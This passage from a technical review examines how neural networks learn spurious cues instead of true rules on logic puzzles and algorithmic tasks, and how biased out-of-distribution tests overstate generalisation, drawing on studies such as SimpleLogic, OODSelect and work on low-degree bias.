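Discarding surplus examples alone would have met only the first criterion. Only 7.3 per cent of RP's 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules had the answer "false", so keeping equal numbers of both answers would have left 339 of them. It would have kept nearly all of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules. The researchers therefore had to generate many more puzzles and select from those. Balancing up to 110 rules would have required about 56 million puzzles and 200 hours on a 40-core processor. They stopped at 80 rules, which covered 90 per cent of RP and required 5.6 million puzzles and 20 hours.

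The table below gives the accuracy in per cent at depth 6.

| Training data | Tested on RP | Tested on balanced RP | Tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The model trained on ordinary RP lost 7.2 points on balanced RP. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to the cue, because the balanced puzzles are a subset of RP. But balancing removes many puzzles that have a large number of rules and a "true" answer, and these may be easier than the rest. The model trained on balanced data had little opportunity to learn the cue, yet it also scored 2.6 points lower on balanced RP than on ordinary RP. If that difference reflects harder puzzles, about 4.6 of the 7.2 points can be attributed to the cue. Enström and colleagues replicated the experiment and found almost the same losses, 6.8 and 2.8 points. BERT did use the number of rules, but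 probably somewhat less than the 7.2-point loss suggests.

### The cost of removing several cues

Designers must generate many more puzzles to balance a dataset for combinations of cues. If a share p of the puzzles with certain properties have the answer "true", and p is more than one half, a designer who balances them by discarding puzzles must generate at least 0.5/(1 − p) puzzles for every one kept. For example, if 2.5 per cent of the answers are "false", the designer must generate at least 20 puzzles for every one kept.

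| Properties of the RP puzzles | Answer is "true" | Puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These factors are lower limits, since other combinations of values may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many cues at once is computationally infeasible.

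That conclusion depends on the method of removal. György and colleagues instead generated RP puzzles by drawing the rules and facts first, then choosing a provable proposition as the query half of the time. If a puzzle contains both provable and unprovable propositions, the two answers are then equally likely for its rules and facts. The number of rules, the number of facts and the branching factor therefore cannot predict the answer, separately or together, and the designer does not need to discard millions of puzzles.

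Cues that involve the query can survive this change. One is how often the query occurs in the puzzle, which correlated more strongly with the answer than the number of rules did in Vompa and Tammet's data. Limiting depth could also bring back some of the original imbalance. Zhang and colleagues are right that nobody can list and remove every cue, but the three cues in their estimate of the effort required are easy to remove.

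### What explains the rest of the loss?

At depth 6, the RP-trained model scored 38.2 points lower on LP than on RP. Balancing the number of rules raised its LP score by 10.8 points, a little over a quarter of that gap. In the replication, balancing recovered 7.2 points of a 45.9-point gap. The remaining loss could come from other cues, or from a partly correct procedure that fails on longer proofs.

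The RP-trained model's scores at lower depths suggest that it learned a partly correct procedure. It solved 96 per cent of LP puzzles at depth 3, even though the cues are linked to the answers differently in those puzzles. It is unlikely to have done so using rough statistics alone. There is less evidence of such a procedure in the LP-trained model, whose accuracy on RP puzzles was close to 50 per cent at depth 2. That model may have relied on the orderly levels of LP puzzles, which RP puzzles lack.

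Vompa and Tammet provide more direct evidence. They trained eight-layer transformers on RP puzzles, added the near-identical pairs that weaken several cues, and also taught the models to write out proofs. When the models had to answer immediately, they scored about 95 per cent on RP at depth 6 but only about 62 per cent on LP, so weakening the known cues had not closed the gap. Longer rules cannot explain the lower LP score, because LP rules have fewer premises on average than RP rules (1.68 compared with 2).

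Increasing the number of layers to 128 made the models' immediate answers on LP about as accurate as those they gave after writing out a proof, for depths up to 6. Van den Broeck had said in his talk that bigger transformers would not solve the problem, because the model was already 99 per cent accurate. Vompa and Tammet's result is evidence against that claim, at least for deeper networks that also learn from proofs. Their models had another advantage over BERT, because the input marked which tokens were facts, premises and conclusions.

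Vompa and Tammet also measured the layer at which the correct answer became readable from the network's internal vectors. When every rule had one premise, the answer became readable after about log₂(proof depth) layers. That fits a method that merges rules, for instance by combining "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", which can double the length of the chain at every layer. When every rule had three premises, the answer took about as many layers as the proof had steps, as it would with forward chaining.

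The network may therefore use a mixture of methods, and merging becomes much harder when rules have several premises. This is only a partial explanation, because forward chaining should need only about one layer per step. Reliable answers required many more, and Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that they cannot say why.

### Learning the steps instead of the answer

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT only on the final answers, and later work shows that this matters a great deal. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a pretrained seq2seq transformer, to produce one proof step at a time. The model outputs a rule that can be applied, and an ordinary program checks it, adds the conclusion to the facts and returns the updated puzzle. This system was more than 99.8 per cent accurate on RP, balanced RP and LP, whichever dataset they trained it on.

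Balancing the training data made practically no difference to this system. The number of rules still predicted the final answer in ordinary RP, but it helps little in choosing the next step. The program also does part of the work, so the model has less to learn than BERT did. Some of the model's remaining errors came from its earlier training on ordinary language, such as writing "courageous" where the rule had "fearless".

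BART did much worse when it had to write the whole proof itself. After training on RP, it scored 84.5 per cent on RP and 75.2 per cent on LP. Training on balanced RP raised the LP score to 83.2 per cent, which suggests that the number of rules still influenced its answers. But BART had not mastered the task even on its own training distribution, so these results are weak evidence about what written proofs can achieve.

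György and colleagues got a far better result with written proofs and no checking program. They trained a ten-layer decoder-only transformer from scratch on a continuous supply of new RP puzzles, using their alternative way of choosing the query. The model wrote out each step of forward chaining and restated the known facts after deriving each new one. It scored 100 per cent on RP and 99.9 per cent on LP. The same kind of model did much worse on both when it had to answer directly. A transformer trained on RP puzzles can therefore learn a procedure that also works on LP. György and colleagues still do not consider this exact learning of the rule, because that requires the correct answer on every input.

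A model that succeeds on both generators has also not been tested on other kinds of variation. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) found that a model trained on SimpleLogic did not improve on other logic datasets. Those datasets vary more in wording, so the failure may be partly due to language.

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler change by replacing familiar propositions with symbols that had never appeared in training. The models wrote out proofs for RP-style puzzles and did well with familiar symbols. A standard transformer failed when even the query was a new symbol, and in its proofs it either ignored the symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. During training, the model had learned not to output the unused symbols, and their vectors had become nearly identical, which made several new symbols hard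 to tell apart. Models generalised to new symbols when the researchers added an attention mechanism for copying, trained them on a wide variety of symbols, and either froze the symbol vectors or reset them regularly.

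## How does a biased test make generalisation look better than it is?

BERT failed on SimpleLogic puzzles from a second generator partly because that generator linked the cues to the answers differently. Many tests keep the same link as the training data, so a model that relies on the cues looks better than it is. The size of the overestimate depends on how often the model follows the cues and how often the cues give the right answer in the test.

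### The accuracy formula

Suppose a model follows the cue on a share s of inputs and computes the true rule, without mistakes, on the rest. Where it follows the cue, it is right as often as the cue is, so its accuracy there equals the test's bias strength, r. Its overall accuracy is

A(r) = s·r + (1 − s).

Suppose the bit added to the XOR task equals the answer in 90 per cent of the training examples. The table compares a model that never follows the bit, one that follows it on 60 per cent of inputs, and one that always follows it.

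| Test | r | s = 0 | s = 0.6 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.9 | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Conflict | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The three models score within 10 points of each other on the in-distribution test, although one always applies the rule and another never does. The model with s = 0.6 scores 24 points higher on the in-distribution test than on the balanced one. For any task with two equally common answers, this gap is s(r − 0.5).

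A network may weigh the cue against a partial computation of the rule instead of switching between two separate methods. The formula still holds if the model is right whenever the cue is right, with s as the share of conflicting inputs on which the model follows the cue. Accuracy is then r + (1 − r)(1 − s), which simplifies to the same formula.

The balanced and conflict tests become nearly the same as the number of possible answers grows. In the copying task with 26 letters, an uninformative cue matches the answer on about one input in 26, so the model with s = 0.6 would score about 42 per cent on a balanced test and 40 per cent on a conflict test.

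*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) includes a balanced test of this kind for in-context learning, in which a model labels a new item using labelled examples in its input. Performance dropped significantly when the new items came from a distribution in which the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label.

### Recovering s from two tests

Real models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the cue. Let c be the model's accuracy on the inputs where it does not follow the cue. The formula becomes

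A(r) = s·r + (1 − s)·c.

One score cannot determine two unknowns, but scores from tests with bias strengths r₁ and r₂ can:

s = [A(r₁) − A(r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂).

If one of the tests is a conflict test, c = A(0)/(1 − s). For example, a model might score 90 per cent in distribution, where r is 0.9, and 36 per cent on a conflict test. Then s = (0.9 − 0.36)/0.9 = 0.6 and c = 0.36/(1 − 0.6) = 0.9. The in-distribution score alone would be misleading, because a model that always followed the cue would also score 90 per cent.

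The calculation assumes that s and c are the same in both tests. They may differ if the conflict examples are also harder, as may have happened when Zhang and colleagues balanced the number of rules in their puzzles. A designer who adds the cue deliberately can avoid this problem by using every input twice and changing only the cue. On XOR, the same two bits would appear once with an added 0 and once with an added 1. This is much harder when the cue is part of the problem, like the number of rules in a logic puzzle, because changing the cue can change the answer.

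The calculation also assumes that there is only one cue. A model could instead follow the first cue on 60 per cent of inputs and a second cue on the rest. If the second cue is right 90 per cent of the time in both tests, this model also scores 90 and 36 per cent, so the calculation again gives c = 0.9, even though the model never computes the rule. The two tests measure reliance on the cue that differs between them, so 1 − s is only an upper limit on how often the model uses the rule.

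The tests must also be large enough. In the example with s = 0.6 and no other mistakes, suppose each test has 1,000 independently drawn examples. The standard error of the estimate of s is about 4 percentage points when the designer compares the in-distribution test with a balanced test, and about 2 points when the designer compares it with a conflict test. The error is smaller with the conflict test because its bias strength differs more from that of the in-distribution test.

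### Longer inputs with the same cue

An OOD test removes a cue only if its designer makes it do so. In a longer version of XOR, for example, the model must decide whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. Each training list has 10 bits, followed by an added bit that equals the answer 90 per cent of the time. A researcher tests length generalisation on lists of 20 bits but generates them with the same program, so the added bit is still right 90 per cent of the time.

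A model with s = 0.6 scores 94 per cent on this test if it can still apply the rule to the longer lists. If it instead guesses whenever it does not follow the cue, it scores 74 per cent, which looks like partial success. The same guessing model would score 50 per cent, or chance, on balanced lists of the same length.

A biased test can even rank models in the wrong order. A model that always follows the added bit scores 90 per cent on lists of any length. Another model might use only the rule but make more mistakes as the lists grow, and score 80 per cent at 20 bits. The first model looks better at length generalisation, although it doesn't count the 1s at all. On a balanced test, it would score 50 per cent and the second model would still score 80.

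Changing the length reveals faults that depend on length, like those of the string-editing models that Zavoral and colleagues trained. *Sequence Length is a Domain* (2021) had already reported such failures in seq2seq transformers, for short outputs as well as very long ones. To separate these faults from reliance on a cue, a researcher needs four tests, two at the old length and two at the new, with the cue intact in one of each pair and balanced in the other. Comparing the two balanced tests shows how well the model applies the rule as inputs grow, and comparing the two tests at each length shows how much the cue contributes.

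### Kirk's study of seq2seq transformers

Kirk (2026) studied this kind of overestimate in *Statistical Bias Leads to Overestimated OOD Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, a paper from the 2025 Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, whose proceedings came out in 2026. According to the abstract, Kirk evaluated seq2seq transformers on several synthetic algorithmic tasks while systematically introducing statistical biases and varying their presence. The models relied heavily on the spurious correlations to produce their answers. The biases could affect performance on OOD data and led to an overestimate of how well the models generalise.

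Kirk also analysed how transformer design choices affect generalisation. The abstract gives no figures and does not rank the designs, so it supports the claim that the problem exists but cannot be used to estimate its size or choose an architecture.

The abstract's evidence that models rely on biases is how they perform on tasks with biases. High accuracy on biased tests would not be enough by itself, because a model that always uses the rule also does well on them. A change in accuracy when the test's bias strength changes is much better evidence. Varying the bias in the training data is a different experiment, because it produces a new model each time and shows how s depends on the training data.

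A nearly identical abstract appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September 2024, under the name of John Mitros and the title *Generalization vs. Memorization in the Presence of Statistical Biases in Transformers*. arXiv administrators removed the submission because the submitter did not have the right to agree to the site's licence at the time. The 2024 abstract states that biases "impair" performance on OOD data, whereas the later one states only that they "can affect" it. The weaker wording fits the formula better, because a model that has learned to follow a cue loses accuracy when the test breaks the cue but may lose none when the test preserves it.

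### Averages over mixed OOD tests

In an OOD test, a cue may give the wrong answer on some inputs and still give the right answer on others. If researchers report only average accuracy, success on the inputs where the cue still works can hide failures on the rest. Suppose the cue is right on 80 per cent of the test inputs. Model A follows it on 50 per cent of all inputs and model B on 90 per cent. On the inputs where they do not follow the cue, both models are right 60 per cent of the time.

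| Test inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, r = 0.9 | 75% | 87% |
| All OOD inputs, r = 0.8 | 70% | 78% |
| OOD inputs where the cue is right | 80% | 96% |
| OOD inputs where the cue is wrong | 30% | 6% |

Model B scores better both in distribution and on the OOD test as a whole, but far worse on the inputs where the cue is wrong.

Evidence of this pattern also comes from real benchmarks, though these use images and online comments rather than algorithmic tasks. Across many models, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line", and many have taken it as a sign that harmful cues are rare in practice. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of OOD test sets where the relationship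 reverses.

Their method, OODSelect, starts with a large and varied collection of models, between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset. The researchers record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly. An optimiser then gives every example j a weight w_j between 0 and 1 and minimises

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − Σ w_j)².

The first term is the correlation across models. The second keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen value S, and λ controls how strictly. The researchers select examples using one group of models and then measure the correlation on models not used in the selection.

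On chest X-rays from a source the models had not trained on, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a selection of 55,000. On pictures from wildlife cameras at a new location, it was 0.89 over the full test set and −0.77 over a selection of 1,000, about a sixth of the images. The effect was much smaller when models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to classify sketches. The largest selection of sketches with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only 6 per cent of the images.

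Salaudeen and colleagues found that the reversal from a positive to a negative correlation persisted, though less strongly, even when the new models had different kinds of architecture. A negative correlation that the optimiser had found by chance would probably not have carried over to new models. The difficulty of the examples does not explain the reversal either, because the examples that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero. Randomly chosen examples kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set.

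These results are good evidence that averages can hide systematic failures, but they do not identify the cues responsible. Some medical conditions were more or less common in the selected X-rays than in the full set, but most of the other datasets lacked the information needed for such a comparison. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images and got inconsistent results. The designer of a synthetic task does not need this search, because the program that generates the inputs can record whether the cue is right for each one. Accuracy can then be reported separately for inputs where the cue is right and inputs where it is wrong.

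Teney, Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are inversely correlated on several real-world datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and question whether benchmarks where the two are strongly positively correlated are suitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

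### OOD datasets that miss known shortcuts

Researchers often use a dataset from another source as their OOD test without knowing whether it breaks the shortcuts their models have learned. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this for question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage of text. This is not an algorithmic task either, but their measure of reliance on shortcuts is easy to transfer.

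They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, a widely used question-answering dataset, first by accuracy on five OOD datasets and then by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question. To measure reliance on each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation examples into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. These groups correspond to r = 1 and r = 0 in the formula. If a model makes no other mistakes, the relative drop equals s.

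The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

| Test set | τ with the ranking by shortcut reliance | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA (OOD) | 0.75 | about 88% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% |
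| SearchQA (OOD) | 0.25 | about 63% |
| Natural Questions (OOD) | 0.09 | about 55% |

An ordinary in-distribution test was therefore a much better guide to shortcut reliance than two of the OOD datasets. Even NewsQA, which was a good guide overall, was a poor guide to which model relied on shortcuts least. The large version of T5, a seq2seq transformer, came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65 per cent when the shortcuts did not work, compared with 3.61 per cent for the model that relied on them least.

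This may be partly because the OOD datasets contain the same shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on SearchQA, its average drop was 16.21 per cent, about five times the 3.17 per cent drop for the same kind of model trained on SQuAD. A SearchQA test may therefore preserve the shortcuts, much like the longer lists that kept the added bit.

However, training on another OOD dataset, TriviaQA, gave a drop of 15.28 per cent, although TriviaQA was the best of the five at ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts, so shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and Natural Questions also matter, because a test may mainly measure how well models handle the format.

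Small differences in these rankings are weak evidence, because there were only ten models and their average drops ranged from 3.61 to 7.15 per cent. The examples that a shortcut cannot solve may also be harder for other reasons, which would inflate the measured reliance on the shortcut. Still, the large differences between the OOD datasets are a good reason to check which shortcuts fail on a test before using it to compare models.

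### High OOD scores and internal mechanisms

Even a near-perfect OOD score may not justify every claim about what a network has learned. *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) studies two algorithmic tasks with coloured objects on a 32-by-32 grid. The network receives the grid and a bit that specifies an action, and it must draw the result. In the first task, the action moves the object in one of two directions. In the second, it rotates the object by 90 or 180 degrees.

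Shape, colour and action each have two values, which gives eight combinations, and the networks trained on four of them. The first OOD test used the three combinations that differ from a training combination in one property. The second used the remaining combination, which differs from every training combination in at least two properties.

This division creates a cue because it leaves only three kinds of object in the training data, two of which always undergo the same action. A network can learn to apply that action whenever it sees those objects and ignore the action bit. Some inputs in the first OOD test require the other action, so the test is a conflict test on those inputs. In nearly all its errors on the first OOD test for movement, the convolutional network moved the correct object in the wrong direction, which is the mistake such a shortcut would cause.

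On the movement task, the share of completely correct pictures was as follows.

| Network | First OOD test | Second OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built pointer network | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | about 40% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | at most 10% | 0% |

The transformer scored zero on the second test, but its wrong pictures generally showed something close to the correct object after the correct action, with a few pixels missing, added or in the wrong colour.

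The pointer network builds its output by copying pixels from the input, so the researchers could map where each pixel came from. The maps confirmed that it copied whole rows and columns, as designed. It had not learned to treat the object as a unit. On the rotation task, where copying rows and columns is much less useful, none of the networks generalised well, although the pointer network solved part of the first OOD test.

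Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that OOD accuracy is not enough to show that a network has learned reusable concepts such as objects and actions. Their experiment supports this conclusion, but it does not show that the pointer network used a shortcut on the movement task. Copying shifted rows and columns can move any object correctly, whatever its shape or colour. The network may therefore have learned a correct method for moving objects that does not extend to rotation.

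Researchers can also check internal mechanisms in ordinary transformers. *Attend or Perish* (2025) introduces a benchmark of algorithmic tasks, including addition, with reference maps of the tokens a model should attend to at each step. A model that gives the right answer while attending to other tokens may be using a shortcut or a different correct method.

Checking the model's attention still depends on the choice of inputs. In Kawata and colleagues' copying task, the attention step that fetches the answer should focus on the middle token under both the rule and the shortcut when the stretches are equal. Researchers therefore need inputs with unequal stretches to distinguish the rule from the shortcut, whether they examine the attention or the answers.

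## When in training does a model use the shortcut, and does it give it up?

A network's reliance on a cue can change a lot during training, and testing only the finished model doesn't show those changes. In most of the experiments described here, the network learned to use the cue early. Whether it later switched to the true rule depended largely on how much of the training data fit the rule but not the cue. Researchers first explained these changes in detail in small networks without attention, and have since tracked similar changes in language models.

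### Why a cue gains weight when the rule already fits

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why training uses a cue at all when the rule is easy to learn and fits every example. Their simplest case is a classifier with two inputs. The first input always equals the answer y, which is +1 or −1. The second is a cue that equals y with probability β, the bias strength. The classifier multiplies the inputs by weights a and b and adds the results to get a score. The loss, which measures how bad the answer is, is exp(−y · score). Its average is

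L = β·e^−(a+b) + (1 − β)·e^−(a−b).

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Both weights start at zero, where every example has the same loss. The first step increases the cue's weight, b, by 2β − 1 times as much as the rule's weight, a. With a bias strength β of 0.9, b therefore starts growing 80 per cent as fast as a.

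Later, the examples that contradict the cue have the largest losses and limit the growth of the cue's weight, b, which levels off at ½ ln(β/(1 − β)), or about 1.1 when β is 0.9. The rule's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, because the updates shrink as the loss falls. The cue's weight is a tenth of the rule's after about 100,000 units of training time (steps multiplied by step size), and a twentieth after about 6 billion.

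Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew, and they prove that the same slow decline occurs in a wider class of linear classifiers. The two-input classifier still answers every example correctly, because a is always larger than b. But the leftover weight causes mistakes when the cue is stronger at test time than in training, or when the evidence for the rule is weaker.

They also describe a geometric skew, which would remain even if training went on forever. Gradient descent on this kind of data eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that get every training example right by a margin of at least 1. On images of handwritten digits, the researchers found that fitting more examples required larger weights. A classifier can avoid much of that increase by using the cue for the majority of examples and the real features only for the minority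 that contradict it.

By their theorem, the cue's weight is at least 1 − 2√q, where q is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything without the cue. If q is 0.01, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, so the classifier gets wrong an example that it had got right by a margin of 1.

To isolate the statistical skew in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a cue for the right class and one with a cue for a wrong class. They then duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates do not change which weights can separate the classes, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from the unequal numbers. Training on the unequal set made both a fully connected network for digits and a ResNet, a type of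 convolutional network, for small photographs less robust when the cue changed.

### Boolean cues and rules of controlled difficulty

In the two-input classifier, the rule was as easy to learn as the cue. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the difficulty of both. Many of their experiments used parity, the product of a set of bits that are each +1 or −1 (XOR is the parity of two bits). In one, the rule was the parity of 10 bits and the cue was the parity of 4 other bits, with a bias strength of 0.9. They mostly trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples. Networks with more layers behaved similarly.

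The network first followed the cue and later learned the rule. Simpler cues delayed learning of the rule more, but even a cue almost as complex as the rule caused a delay. The effect of bias strength was small up to a threshold and then rose steeply. Even at a bias strength of 0.99, the network eventually learned the rule perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because learning the cue weakens the training signal for the rule. A network that has learned only the cue does best by giving the cue's answer a probability of β, the bias strength. Once one part of the network does this, the training signal for the rule in the remaining part is multiplied by 4β(1 − β). This leaves 96 per cent of the signal at a bias strength of 0.6, 36 per cent at 0.9 and 4 per cent at 0.99. The calculation assumes that the network divides neatly into two parts, but it fits the steep rise in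 the delay at high bias strengths.

The network did divide roughly this way. Some hidden units developed large weights on the cue's bits and others on the rule's bits. The units that had learned the cue mostly kept it, even after the network as a whole learned the rule.

To test whether a network still encoded the cue, the researchers retrained only its last layer to predict the cue on balanced data. If the retrained layer could do this, the earlier layer still carried information about the cue. At high bias strengths, this information remained even after long training, and the last layer's original weights on the cue also stayed high. At a bias strength of about 0.6, the information faded as the network learned the rule. A model can therefore answer by the rule and still detect the cue internally.

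The shortcut persists because the cue is right more often than wrong, so adding a little of it still lowers the loss when the network's confidence in the rule is high but finite. At a bias strength of 0.9, the best contribution from the cue falls only from about 2.2 to 1.1 as confidence in the rule grows. In the two-input classifier, b settled at the lower value.

A network sometimes learns the cue and the rule at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this when both were staircase functions, which add up terms such as x1, x1·x2 and x1·x2·x3, so learning each term helps the network learn the next. This is a problem for methods that stop training early and assume that the examples the network still gets wrong are the ones that contradict the cue.

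*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that a linear cue can dominate XOR, and follows the competition between them through training. The weights on the cue grow exponentially at first, then more slowly, but by then they are large enough to suppress the learning of XOR. The theorem covers only about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue, so it shows that the cue delays the learning of XOR but doesn't rule out that the network learns it later. The theorem also assumes that the share of examples that contradict the cue shrinks towards zero as the number of input bits grows.

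When that share stays constant, however, the cue's weights can eventually grow beyond the level its reliability justifies, and the contradicting examples then push them back down. In simulations with enough such examples, several hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500. Here too, separate groups of units represented the cue and the rule, and the cue did not disappear completely.

These results come from networks without attention, but there is some similar evidence from transformers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), the share of the weights devoted to a heuristic first rose and then fell during training, while the algorithm's share grew. The outcome depended on which graphs were in the training data.

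### The preference for low-degree functions

If the cue gives the right answer on every training example, what the network learns depends on its inductive bias, as in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's ambiguous tasks. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposed that gradient descent leads fully connected networks and transformers towards low-degree functions.

Any function of ±1 bits can be written as a sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product. Suppose the target is x1·x2, which has degree 2, and x1 is always +1 in training. The function x2, which has degree 1, then fits the training data equally well.

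| x1 | x2 | True answer, x1·x2 | Low-degree fit, x2 | Seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

A network that learns x2 scores 100 per cent on inputs like those in training and 0 per cent whenever x1 is −1.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, proved that some simple models have this preference, including the random features model, a two-layer network that keeps its random first layer fixed and trains only the output weights. If those weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest weights. With d input bits, fitting a product of k bits takes weights whose squares sum to on the order of d^k. For 15 input bits, that is about 15 for x2 and 225 for x1·x2, so the model learns x2.

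The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers on 15 bits, with x1·x2 as one of the targets, and left out all inputs in which both bits were −1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the remaining inputs is x1 + x2 − 1, which gives −3 instead of +1 on the missing ones. The transformers learned something very close to this polynomial. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found the same failure on this task in all five runs, with 100 per cent accuracy on the kinds of input seen in training and 0 per cent on the missing kind. Accuracy on the missing kind rose to 100 per cent when they built the relevant connections into the attention layer, so the preference for the lowest-degree fit is not a fixed property of transformers.

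The preference also helps explain some failures on longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues consider the parity of many bits when each training example has at most r bits equal to −1. A function of degree r or less always fits such data. When they trained a fully connected network on 15-bit parity, it learned less of the true parity function as they lowered r.

### Where the preference weakens

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gave an early counterexample, in which the target was 1 only if all the input bits were 1. The last five bits never changed in training, so the lowest-degree fit ignores them, but the transformer learned a function that used them. The paper suggests that "all bits are 1" is easier for a transformer to represent than a function that leaves some bits out. Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every input bit matters to the answer. In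 their experiment with the parity of four bits, a transformer almost recovered the true function when there were no other bits, but returned to the low-degree fit when they added a few irrelevant bits.

They found another exception in transformers with causal attention, the masked attention used in decoder-only models. Without a position encoding, and with the first bit fixed at +1, such a model learned on average 0.45·x2 + 0.55·x1·x2. When x1 is −1, this gives −0.10·x2, which has the correct sign but is close to zero. When the second bit was fixed instead, the model learned almost exactly the low-degree fit.

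Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, tested inputs with more than two possible values. The target was again x1·x2, but each input could be −1, 0 or 1, and in every training example at least one of x1 and x2 was 1. The lowest-degree fit is still x1 + x2 − 1. Their transformer instead came very close to

½(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1·x2 − x2² + x1²·x2²),

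which has degree 4. The table compares the two fits on the combinations missing from training.

| x1, x2 | True answer | Lowest-degree fit | Fit close to the transformer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The function the transformer learned is closer to the true function but still wrong on three of the four combinations, so a weaker preference for low-degree functions doesn't mean that a model has learned the rule.

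The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a rate a tenth as large, the transformer had not settled on any function after 6 million steps, although the product x1·x2 already contributed substantially. Pushkin and colleagues note that they trained for longer than the earlier experiments with bits, which stopped once the loss was low, so some of the difference may come from training time. The preference persisted when the correct answer was always 1 and x1 never changed. In that case, the transformer learned the constant and ignored x1.

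### Frequency, position and the correct comparison

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The comparison follows an exact rule, but the model also has to recall facts, so the task is only partly algorithmic.

A model could choose the country that appears more often in its training text. This cue is useful because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). It fails for France and Brazil, since the training text for the larger models in the study mentions France about three times as often as Brazil. A model could also always choose the country in a particular position in the question, such as the first. The test presents every pair in both orders, so this is right exactly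 half the time, the same as guessing.

The main experiments used transformers with 163 million parameters and the GPT-2 architecture. Chan and colleagues trained each one from scratch on 1.1 billion tokens and repeated every condition with three random seeds. Most of the data was ordinary text. Sentences that stated a correct comparison in the same form as the test questions made up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent of the data.

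Every 200 steps, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here predicts which of the two countries the language model will choose. It used three pieces of information:

- how often each country had appeared in the training data so far, as a log ratio
- a constant preference for the first or second position
- the true areas of the two countries, as a log ratio.

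They then removed one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the regression became at predicting the model's choices. They call this loss the drop-one accuracy. For example, if the full regression predicts 85 per cent of the choices and only 70 per cent without frequency, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 15 points. The measure can understate the importance of correlated features such as frequency and area, because each can partly replace the other when it is removed.

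The results for country area depended strongly on the amount of task data.

| Task data | Frequency | Position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Does not emerge |
| 0.01% | Same | Lasts to the end | Does not emerge |
| 0.1% | Same | Short phase | Emerges at about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | No phase | Emerges within 1,000 steps |

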